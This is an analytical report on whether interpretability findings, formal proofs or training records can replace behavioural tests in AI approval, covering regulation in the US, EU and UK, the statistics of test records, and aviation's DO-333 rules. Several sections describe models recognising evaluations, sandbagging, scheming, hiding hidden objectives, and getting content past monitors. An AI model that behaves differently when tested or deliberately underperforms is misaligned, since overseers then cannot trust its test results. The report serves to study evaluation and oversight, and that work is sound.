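# When Interpretability, Proofs or Training Records Can Replace Behavioural Tests in AI Approval

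## The approval decision and the kinds of evidence it can rest on

In an approval decision, a regulator, an outside evaluator or a company allows, restricts or refuses the release or use of an AI system. Decision-makers rely mostly on behavioural tests, in which testers give the system prompts or tasks and record what it does. Evidence can also come from studying a model's internal workings, proving mathematical statements about it, or documenting how its developer trained it. People disagree about whether such evidence should ever let a developer skip or shorten a test, though few would object to a developer submitting it along with test results.

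Suppose a developer wants permission to release a new language model. The reviewer's checklist includes a test for hidden objectives, meaning goals that a model pursues while appearing to pursue the ones its developer intended. The test is expensive because it takes perhaps several weeks of simulated office work, in which testers give the model chances to sabotage a task and watch whether it takes them. The developer asks to skip the test because its own research team has analysed the model's activations (the numbers a network computes between prompt and answer) and found no sign of a hidden objective. The reviewer must decide whether that analysis can replace the test.

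The developer is making an absence claim, a claim that a system lacks some property. Not finding the property is weak evidence unless the search would probably have found it if it were there. The developer also chose and ran the search, and wants to release the system. But the behavioural test may be weak evidence too, because a model with a hidden objective would have a reason to behave well whenever it could tell it was being tested. If the test is weak, dropping it loses little evidence, and the internal analysis could even be more reliable.

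### Terms

In a behavioural evaluation, or behavioural test, testers judge a system only by its outputs and actions on inputs they choose. In red-teaming, for example, people try to provoke a model into doing something it shouldn't, such as explaining how to make a nerve agent.

Mechanistic evidence here means interpretability findings, formal proofs and training-process evidence, though in many papers the term covers interpretability alone. An interpretability finding is a claim about what a model represents or computes, based on its activations or its weights (the learned numbers that define it). One example is the claim that a certain pattern of activity appears whenever the model writes something it represents as false. A formal proof shows mathematically that a precisely stated property holds for every input in a stated range. For instance, an engineer might prove that a small network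 steering a drone never commands a bank of more than 30 degrees for any sensor readings within their normal limits. Training-process evidence consists of records or experiments that show what data, rewards and checks shaped a model, such as a log showing that the developer filtered virology papers out of the training data.

A reviewer gives credit for a piece of evidence by accepting that it meets a requirement that would otherwise need another activity, usually a test. If the reviewer reads the drone proof and removes a hundred hours of simulated flight from the test plan, the reviewer has given the proof credit for those hours. This is also a substitution, because the proof replaces the test evidence. If the developer submits the proof and still has to run the hundred hours, the proof is a supplement. A bad supplement wastes the reviewer's time, but a bad substitution is more serious because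 it removes a test that might have caught a fault.

Reviewers increasingly expect all of this material to arrive as a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given context of operation. A hospital supplier might argue, for example, that a triage assistant is safe enough for one ward where a nurse approves every suggestion, and attach the error rates. A safety case has three parts: a claim, which is a true-or-false statement about the system; evidence, which is an artefact that establishes facts; and an argument, which is the rule that links the evidence to the claim. In the hidden-objective request, the claim is that the model has no such objective, and the evidence is the team's null result. The argument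 is that the method would have found a hidden objective if there were one. The developer may well have left this argument out, and a reviewer should spend most of the available time on it.

Lee and colleagues sort the evidence in AI safety cases into seven families, and give mechanistic evidence and formal methods their own families alongside empirical testing. The taxonomy is descriptive, so listing a kind of evidence doesn't imply that it can replace another. They also state flatly that the internal mechanisms of large neural networks are not interpretable in causal or mechanistic terms, unlike aircraft and reactors, which engineers build to a specification and can therefore analyse part by part. Taken alone, that statement would let a reviewer refuse any request to replace behavioural tests with mechanistic evidence. But their decision to give mechanistic evidence its own family suggests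 a softer reading, that some internal findings are useful but none can yet support a safety case alone.

### Who decides today

As of December 2026, developers make most approval decisions about their own models. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) identifies two judgement calls in the system card (the safety document published with a model) for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. First, OpenAI counted it as a success when Astra refused to attempt a dangerous task during a capability test, as it sometimes did. A model that refuses may be unable to do the task or merely unwilling, so this choice errs on the side of overstating what the model can do. Second, OpenAI released Astra even though the card reports that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, and it treated the model's underlying alignment as the main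 safeguard.

The second call looks a little like a substitution that a company approved for itself, letting confidence in the model's aims make up for a weaker view of its reasoning. How much this matters depends on where the confidence came from. If it came from further behavioural tests, mechanistic evidence played no part in it. Martino Lena complains that outsiders have little to contest when a company presents choices like these as technical method.

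### The United States

No federal agency has a general power to license AI models, and the order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 does not create one. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs several agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" ("frontier" usually means the most capable general-purpose systems). The agencies must also design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together. The public may get the model later still, although press accounts tend to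 describe the period as 30 days before public release. A closing clause bars anyone from reading that section of the order as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

Officials finished the framework on time but have not published it. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the government classified the benchmarks and thresholds. It did not classify the framework itself. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Representatives of more than ten companies met officials at the White House on 4 August. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites two people familiar with the meeting as saying that the administration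 will not, for now, apply the framework's tests to open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download).

The order uses benchmark scores, which are behavioural evidence, on one family of risks. It does not mention interpretability, proofs or training records. It also does not set a test that a developer must pass before release, so strictly speaking there is nothing for other evidence to replace. The unpublished framework may be different, but a developer without access to it cannot check.

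Ten days after the order, the government showed that it could stop a model without a licensing scheme. On 12 June Anthropic took its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a directive against their use by foreign nationals. Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* reports that Anthropic had released Fable widely that same week but had limited Mythos, the stronger model, to a restricted group because of fears about cyberattacks. The government did not publish the directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that outsiders know its legal basis only from Anthropic, which described an export-control order citing "national security authorities". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the restrictions in a letter dated 30 June, after 18 days by the count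 in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

That refusal and the permission that followed amounted to an approval decision. 高 writes that at the end of the same month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved access case by case. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls this a soft compliance system because the programme is nominally voluntary, but a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. Five Democratic senators wrote to ask for the criteria. A developer who wanted to offer an internal analysis in place of a test would also need the criteria, to show that the analysis met them.

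California took a more open route with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks and how it reviews those assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. It must also publish summaries of the assessments when it releases a new frontier model, but the state does not approve the release. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, companies hold most of the expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and empowers public bodies to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar legal frameworks.

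SB 53 refers to "assessments" without prescribing a method. It doesn't mention interpretability or formal proof, and it doesn't require developers to hand over training records. A developer could probably base its assessment of hidden objectives on an internal analysis alone, as long as its published framework provided for that and its public statements were not misleading. The state would be permitting this only by not prohibiting it. The statute does address hidden objectives after the fact, by requiring developers to report certain safety incidents. One kind of reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

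### The European Union

European law comes nearest to a detailed set of rules on evidence, although it doesn't make general-purpose models wait for a permit either. Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must conduct and document adversarial testing, the one method the Article requires by name. An interpretability study could well count as part of a state-of-the-art evaluation, but on a plain reading it could not replace the adversarial testing. A provider who follows neither an approved code of practice nor a harmonised standard may show "alternative adequate means of compliance", but the duty they must comply with still includes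 the testing.

The Act requires several kinds of training evidence. Annex IV sets out the technical file for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. As adopted in 2024, it requires the general logic of the system, the main design choices, what the developer designed the system to optimise, the training methods, the origin of the training data, and signed and dated test reports. Annex XI, the parallel list for general-purpose models, also requires both a description of the training process and evaluation results. Neither annex has a rule for substituting one entry for another, and neither explicitly requires interpretability findings. If a provider described the "general logic" with a circuit (a subset of a model's components said to produce a given behaviour), a second analyst might find a different one.

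The amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, and that Parliament and the member states negotiated during 2026, did not change this. The proposal mainly delayed the start of the high-risk duties, to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. It also extended simplified paperwork to somewhat larger firms.

Enforcement for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documentation under Article 91, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93, including withdrawal of a model from the market. Article 92 allows the Commission to seek access to a model through technical means that include source code, so its evaluations can examine more than a model's answers to prompts. But the Office acts on models that providers have already decided to release.

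Most providers show compliance through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter is the most informative regulatory text on this question. Signatories must send the AI Office a report on each model, including how they trained it and on what data. The chapter's examples of evaluation methods are mostly behavioural (question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations), but they also include "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw. Its examples of safety measures include techniques that give quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour, which might include formal proofs.

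The chapter also contains something close to a substitution. A provider need not bring in independent external evaluators for a given risk if it can show that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has been through the full process. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks, and the provider must know of no difference in architecture, capabilities or safeguards that would foreseeably raise the risk. Knowledge of how the provider built the model therefore helps replace an outside test, but the benchmarks are still required, and the inference relies on a similar model that evaluators have already examined. This is much less than accepting a null result about a new model's aims. A recital goes further in spirit. If a provider can demonstrate equal or better safety by alternative and more efficient means, the drafters want others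 to consider adopting them, though the recital includes no test for "equal".

Martino Lena doubts that the Code helps the Office much. It names the stages of development at which a provider must disclose information but lets the provider decide what is relevant and how to describe it. Even where the safety chapter requires a justification, such as for the criteria for accepting a level of risk, the provider has some discretion over what counts as adequate. A provider can therefore comply while disclosing little. This is a serious limitation for a reviewer considering a substitution request, who needs to know about the searches the developer didn't run as well as the one it did.

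### The United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is a respected testing body with no statutory basis. It tests models that companies choose to share. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the House of Commons published on 18 November, points out that the Institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when the Institute and a company disagree about safety. Martino Lena cites the example of Anthropic, which did not give the Institute pre-release access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had already called the wider legal landscape "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to co-ordinate them.

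The Commons committee lists ten gaps, including the lack of statutory powers to access models, of independent verification of safety claims, of "safety-proof evidence before release", and of any power to restrict or halt deployment. Closing those four would give Britain something like an approval regime. In its summary, the committee calls for evidence but doesn't specify what kind, which leaves open whether evidence about a model's internals and training could replace behavioural tests.

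Ministers have not acted on the committee's call for legislation. Two months before the report appeared, the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), told the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out new principles on AI safety to MPs. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the exchange, and Byrne saw many of the report's principles in what Burnham said. Burnham called for "a new conversation about AI" and read from a letter in which the Institute warned that companies now use AI to build their next models. A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a UK law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). A British reviewer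 therefore has no statutory test to waive, and a developer who dislikes the Institute's terms can decline to share the model.

### Does approval regulation fit frontier AI?

None of these regimes is approval regulation in the strict sense. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before a later step, such as releasing a product, and uses the resulting data to decide whether the firm may take that step. The US Food and Drug Administration's control of new medicines is the example most people have in mind. Under this definition, a regime needs both compulsory testing and a veto. Europe has compulsory evaluation and powers to intervene, but it does not require models to be approved. The US government has used something like a veto, but has made its testing voluntary.

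The case for joining the two rests largely on incentives. A regulator usually sets a higher bar for launch than a firm would set for itself, so firms test more than they otherwise would and keep closer to the methods the regulator specifies. The veto also gives the regulator a reason to check how firms ran the tests, and some power to set the rules for those tests. A firm that expects to bring many products to the same agency also has a reason to protect its reputation there. This matters for replacing behavioural tests with other evidence, because a developer who oversold one internal analysis would be trusted less at its next application if the regulator found out.

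According to 高, Anthropic wants mandatory testing and independent evaluation, and supports a government power to block high-risk releases. OpenAI favours a single federal standard that overrides state laws. Google favours an independent body, with industry backing and federal oversight, to verify voluntary audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on models themselves and argue that open models help competition and defensive security. Most of these positions match the companies' commercial interests, which is a reason to assess the arguments separately from the companies making them.

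Carpenter and Ezell are sceptical that drug approval can be transferred simply to AI, and they give four reasons. First, a drug regulator approves a molecule, but it's much less clear what the regulator would approve when a developer keeps updating a model and customers fine-tune it. Second, harms from AI are subject to Knightian uncertainty, which means nobody can attach probabilities to them. Third, those harms may spread from one place to another. Fourth, the work is divided among many actors, so the firm that trained a model may know little about the product it ends up in.

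The product problem is worse for mechanistic evidence than for tests. An interpretability finding or a proof applies to one particular set of weights. Lee and colleagues note that companies often build on models whose makers can change them without notice, which undermines the assumption that anyone can freeze the system after certifying it. Test results go out of date too, but a company that has only bought access to a model can rerun the tests, while it can't repeat an analysis of activations it can't see.

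Carpenter and Ezell also list conditions that make approval workable for drugs, and two matter here. First, the regulator can observe that a test took place, because researchers register trials and outside professionals help to run them. No similar system exists for an interpretability team's work inside a company, so if the team runs a dozen unsuccessful searches and one reassuring one, outsiders may see only the reassuring one. Second, the regulator knows roughly what could go wrong. Liver damage, for example, is a standard worry with new drugs, and pharmacologists have measurements for it and statistics from large samples.

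Carpenter and Ezell present these only as arguments against carelessly copying the FDA. They think policy experiments and better evaluation methods could overcome some of the difficulties. They also answer critics who would rely on liability law or self-regulation by arguing that approval already coexists with such tools in many fields. That seems right as far as it goes, but the condition about known harms is hardest to meet in the hidden-objective case, because no one can say how often released models have hidden objectives, or how often the weeks of simulated office work would expose one. A regulator with a full veto would still have to decide how well the developer's internal analysis must perform, but nobody has measured the performance of the test that the analysis is meant to replace.

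## What a passed behavioural test establishes

Suppose the developer in the hidden-objective request runs the test after all. Over several weeks of simulated office work, the model gets a thousand chances to sabotage a task and takes none of them. The reviewer needs to know how much reassurance this result should provide, because waiving the test means giving up that reassurance.

### What tests do well

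A behavioural test can cover the whole system. If the product is a model with tools, a memory and an output filter, testers can run them together and may catch faults that appear only when the parts interact. An analysis of the model's activations would miss most of those faults.

Testers also don't need a theory of how the model works. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) points out that authorities let a surgeon practise without a theory of her cognition. They want evidence that she is competent in a defined role, and they monitor her results and can withdraw permission. The paper recommends that regulators treat AI in the same way, one use at a time, with findings about internals as one input among several. It argues that tests alone are not enough, partly because a model can pass a benchmark and still drift after release.

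Tests are most convincing when a model succeeds. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one set of cybersecurity tasks. Unless the answers had leaked, this shows that it can do such tasks, and no finding about its weights could overturn that. In a newer set, it solved none of 13 challenges from start to finish, which is much less informative. If the 13 are a random sample of comparable challenges, the score is still compatible with a model that can solve about a fifth of such challenges.

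### What a clean record shows

The arithmetic behind that "fifth" applies to any clean record. Let p be the chance that the system fails on one trial, and assume that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

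A thousand clean episodes of office work therefore put the bound at 0.3% per episode. If customers give the model a million such tasks a day, that bound allows for up to 3,000 acts of sabotage daily. Getting the bound down to one in a million would take 3 million clean episodes. A single failure among them would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, so testers would need to run more episodes to reach the same target.

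The same rule applies to hours of operation. Engineers of safety-critical systems such as aircraft controls sometimes aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing this by testing would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single copy of the system.

Two papers from 1993 made this a standard result in software engineering. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* showed that the usual shortcuts don't avoid the problem. One shortcut is to extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as engineers fix faults, but this still requires far too much testing. Another is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. The calculated reliability is excellent if the versions fail independently, but at such low failure rates nobody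 can run enough trials to check that they do.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini considered a reviewer who starts with no strong view about a system's failure rate and treats all rates as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, this reviewer would put the chance of another t hours without one at only about one half. To be confident of no more than one failure per billion hours after a test of feasible length, a reviewer would have to have been nearly confident of it beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini also considered combining tests with other kinds of evidence, such as good engineering practice, and concluded that this helps, but not enough to establish such low rates.

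AI developers can test faster than aircraft makers because they can run many copies of a model at once. A million copies would complete 3 billion hours of testing in about four months. The expense might be tolerable for a very important model, but the bound covers only the conditions that the testers sampled. Konrad and colleagues cite a field experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to get one complex managerial task right. A billion hours of testing a model on drafting invoices would therefore provide little evidence about how it handles a merger.

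### When a model can recognise the test

More trials also don't help if the model behaves differently in tests than in use. A model with a hidden objective has a reason to do just that, and Bayes' rule gives the consequence:

P(hidden | pass) = P(pass | hidden) × P(hidden) / P(pass)

This example assumes a 10% prior chance that the model has a hidden objective, and that a model without one always passes. The 10% is illustrative, since nobody knows the true figure. If a model with a hidden objective passes 90% of the time, the overall probability of a pass is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.99, and the chance of a hidden objective after a pass is 0.09/0.99, or 9.1%. If such a model passes only 5% of the time, the chance after a pass is 0.005/0.905, or about 0.6%.

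A reviewer who waives the weaker test therefore accepts a risk of 10% instead of 9.1%, which might be reasonable if it saves several weeks. Waiving the stronger test means accepting 10% instead of 0.6%. The model would have passed in both cases, and the two test reports could look identical. The tests differ in how often a concealing model would pass, which a reviewer can't learn from the pass itself.

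Repeating the weak test helps only if a concealing model that passed once could fail a later run. If each run gave such a model an independent 10% chance of slipping up, ten passes in a row would lower the risk to 3.7%. But if the 90% means that nine in ten concealing models can recognise this particular test and will pass it every time, the first pass lowers the risk to 9.1% and further passes leave it there. After a thousand passes, the 3/n bound would still shrink to 0.3%, which is correct for the model's behaviour when it knows it is being tested.

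A weak test still has some value, because it catches one concealing model in ten and, under these assumptions, a failure is conclusive. It may be worth using for a regulator who sees many models, even if each pass provides little evidence.

### Measured awareness and underperformance

Researchers can't yet say how often a concealing model would pass a given test, but they have measured a related property, evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Needham and colleagues made the baseline measurement in 2025 by showing models transcripts of tests and of real use and asking which was which. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92, as Konrad and colleagues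 report.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, September 2026) updated the measurement using 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. It asked each of 12 models up to five either-or questions per transcript, chosen to get the best score from that model. Scores ran from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The transcripts and questions differ from those of 2025, so the rise from 0.83 to 0.89 can't be read as a year's progress. On transcripts of agents carrying out tasks, the best score in 2025 was already 0.95. Comparisons within a company are cleaner, and at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the newest model tested scored highest of that company's models. All three have released stronger models since.

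Li and colleagues regard these scores as an upper bound, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. But they also have to assume that models answer honestly. A model could hide its awareness by giving wrong answers, which would make the scores too low.

Models also show signs of recognising tests without being asked. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research, a testing organisation, found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about evaluations in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming. Anthropic found that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicions of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations) could separate test prompts from real ones in all six open-weight models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 in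 each. A model can therefore represent the distinction without ever mentioning it. Several groups have changed how models behave by suppressing this internal signal.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. In *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% with a simulated auditor built for red-teaming. They usually acted more safely when they recognised a scenario as a test, but sometimes less safely. Gemini would therefore probably misbehave in more than 2–3% of the same scenarios if it took them to be real.

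Capability tests have the reverse problem, because the reassuring result is that the model fails, and a model can fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Konrad and colleagues cite experiments by van der Weij and others, who showed that people can prompt or train language models to underperform selectively on tests of dangerous capabilities. There is less evidence on whether released models do so unprompted. Google ran automated checks for sandbagging on Gemini 3 Pro in every risk area, and staff also read transcripts by hand for two of them. They found places where the model indicated that it knew its environment was synthetic, but no sandbagging. That last finding is itself an absence claim, and it depends on how well the checks would have caught subtle underperformance. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) now has a separate section on "evaluation awareness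 and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

### Google DeepMind's inability case

In 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a safety case that relies heavily on tests a model failed. DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer didn't intend. It argued only about what the model could do, because showing that the model's aims were good would have been harder. It claimed that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness, the ability to work out and use facts about its own deployment, to cause severe harm. It then used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness to argue that Gemini fell short.

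Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined the argument from outside. Six people spent about a day a week on it for three months, using Assurance 2.0, a method from safety-critical systems engineering. They first read the case separately, so as not to influence one another, and listed their doubts. Then they went through the argument claim by claim and recorded "defeaters", reasons why a step might not hold. They drew up their own list of ways the model could cause harm, and wrote counter-cases against the parts the argument most depended on. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the tendency of a case's writers to believe it.

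They weighed each test result by asking whether it would be more expected if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false, which is the comparison used in Bayes' rule. They declined to publish numbers because the probabilities would be too subjective and the tests overlapped. They concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro performs poorly on these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the stealth or awareness that would matter in real deployment.

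Much of the gap comes from how little the tests covered. In nine of the eleven awareness tests, the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so Barrett and colleagues count about three distinct tests. They think two of the five stealth tests gave real support. In one, the model had to cover its tracks, and in the other it had to get prohibited content past a monitor. Two others pointed weakly the other way, including one in which models swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time. The tests also mainly covered the model by itself in single sessions, while a deployed system could gain awareness from its tools, its memory or anything an employee pastes into the prompt.

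Barrett and colleagues also question what a failure means. A model that never edits the configuration file may not have understood its situation, or it may have understood and chosen not to act. DeepMind acknowledged that such sandbagging was possible but, according to the review, took no measures against it. The argument then risks being circular, because a model aware enough to be a concern could also hide its awareness. This is probably their most serious objection, though some failed tests are still useful. Deliberate underperformance is less likely if the transcripts show the model trying hard and getting stuck.

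Even perfect tests would leave DeepMind's other premise unproven, that severe harm requires great stealth. The review team offers two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Both show that ordinary oversight can let a disastrous change through even when nobody is hiding anything. DeepMind could fairly answer that these were accidents and that its argument concerned scheming, but its headline claim covered any severe harm from a misaligned model.

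Another objection is that black-box testing can't demonstrate the failure probabilities of around one in a billion that systems capable of severe harm typically need. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't much help a reviewer choose between kinds of evidence, because no interpretability method can demonstrate such a rate for a large language model either. Barrett and colleagues also held the case to the standard of a deployment decision, although they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it to make one.

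DeepMind's part in the review was small. It clarified what the headline claim meant before the project began, and had a chance to comment on a draft. It had also conceded many of the defeaters in its own paper, including evaluation awareness and the small number of people in its human baselines.

Google has since changed how it uses these tests. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days before the review appeared on 27 April 2026, made stealth and situational awareness a "tracked capability level". Once a model reaches that level, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk, and may take into account the model's alignment and the defences around it. A model that reaches none of the framework's capability levels counts as an acceptable risk for deployment. For these risks, failing the tests can therefore still be enough for release.

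Google's safety judgement for Gemini 3 Pro depended heavily on such failures. The model solved three of the eleven awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges, with 50 attempts at each. By the 3/n rule, a model that never solves a challenge in 50 attempts could still have a success rate of nearly 6% on it. Outside evaluators also found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google still judged severe harm very unlikely, because the model lacked the stealth and situational awareness to cause it.

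## How aviation rules let a proof replace a test

Aviation authorities, chiefly the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), approve aircraft software without 3 billion hours of testing, largely by checking how the manufacturer developed and verified it. The main standard is DO-178C, which industry and regulators wrote together through two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe. These bodies issued it in late 2011 along with DO-333, a supplement on formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software). DO-333 sets out when a manufacturer may drop a test because it has proved the same thing mathematically. Both documents assume that people write the software from requirements, so machine learning needs separate rules. DO-333 is still useful to someone judging an AI developer's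 request to replace a test, because it lists what the authorities required before a proof could do so in aviation.

### How authorities approve airborne software

A manufacturer first works out what could happen if the software failed. This determines the software's design assurance level, from A (a failure could be catastrophic) to E (a failure would not affect safety). At Airbus, fly-by-wire, warning and communication software is typically at levels A to C, and maintenance software at D or E, according to *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues). Each level except E has a list of numbered objectives, which gets longer as the level rises. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (Joyce, 2011) counts 66 objectives for level A in the previous edition, DO-178B.

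The objectives cover each stage of the software's development. Engineers turn the requirements for the whole system into high-level requirements for the software, such as "the program never enters this error state". They then write low-level requirements specifying the outputs each function must compute from its inputs. Programmers write source code to meet those requirements, and a compiler translates it into the executable code that runs on the aircraft's computer. At each step, someone must check that the result complies with what came before. Reviews and analyses are enough for the requirements and the source code, but under DO-178B the manufacturer had to test the executable code.

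Testers derive their cases from the requirements, not from the code, and include abnormal inputs as well as normal ones. To judge whether they have tested enough, they check that every requirement has a test and measure structural coverage, which is how thoroughly the tests exercised the code. At level A, full coverage requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a line of code deploys the thrust reversers when the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever, this takes three cases: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true.

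If some code never runs in these tests, a test or a requirement may be missing. The code may also be dead, meaning nothing can reach it, or deliberately switched off. Joyce stresses another possibility, unintended functionality, where code does something not covered by any requirement. This is aviation's closest equivalent to the hidden objective in the AI developer's request, and structural coverage is one of the main ways to find it.

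Some projects spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development, according to *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013). Manufacturers therefore had a commercial reason to want credit for proofs.

### Why proofs earned little credit under DO-178B

DO-178B, from 1992, mentioned formal methods only as a possible alternative. Joyce explains that the applicant alone had to persuade the authority to accept them. Many objectives also referred explicitly to tests. A manufacturer could prove that a function met its requirements for every input and still have to meet an objective on structural coverage, with no tests from which to measure it. One user of the standard complained that there were no objective criteria for evaluating a formal methods project.

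Airbus got credit for proofs on its A380 airliner by presenting them as an alternative method of compliance and working out the terms with the authorities, who apparently took some persuading. In 2005 RTCA and EUROCAE began revising the standard and assigned formal methods to a subgroup with members from Airbus, Dassault-Aviation, NASA, the FAA and EASA, among others. Joyce, also a member, describes the aim as making formal methods "at least as good as" a conventional approach.

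DO-333 applies only if a manufacturer wants to use formal analysis in place of some of the testing. Engineers who run a proof tool just to find bugs can ignore it. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020), an explanatory paper with no official force, points out that a proof leaves the objectives for the executable code unchanged. The manufacturer must still show that the code complies with its requirements and copes with abnormal inputs. Using a proof affects the separate objectives for checking that the verification was good enough.

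### Conditions on the proof

Brahmi and colleagues work through a small function, taken from a real Airbus driver, that reports whether a data transfer has finished. The function must read a 32-bit status register exactly once. It returns "busy" if the register's busy bit is 1, "error" if the busy bit is 0 and the error bit is 1, and "OK" otherwise. A tester could try all four settings of those two bits and still miss a mistake that made the result also depend on one of the other 30 bits. A proof covers all 4.3 billion values the register can hold.

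Brown, Delseny and colleagues were still helping to draft the conditions for such a proof when they described them in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* in 2010. First, the manufacturer must write the requirement in a notation with a precise mathematical meaning. Airbus writes it as a contract, which specifies what must be true when the function starts and what must be true when it finishes.

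Someone must then check that the formal version is faithful to the original requirement. It may be simpler than the original, but anything true of it must also be true of the original. Joyce gives the example of a system that controls a power supply, where inputs x and y can each turn the power on and input z turns it off. An engineer who left y out of the model could prove that after z the power stays off until the next x, which is false. To be conservative, the simplified model must allow for the power coming on without x. Joyce worries that it isn't clear how an applicant should show that a formal model is conservative in this sense when the original is informal.

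The method of proof must also be sound, meaning that it never reports that a property holds when it might not. A sound tool may still raise false alarms, such as a warning about a division by zero that can never happen, but these waste an engineer's time without hiding a fault. Tests don't meet this standard, because software can pass them and still fail on untested inputs. Brown and colleagues note that a finite set of tests generally can't verify a requirement containing "always" or "never", while a proof sometimes can. Proofs are therefore most useful for showing that something is absent, as long as someone can state precisely what that is.

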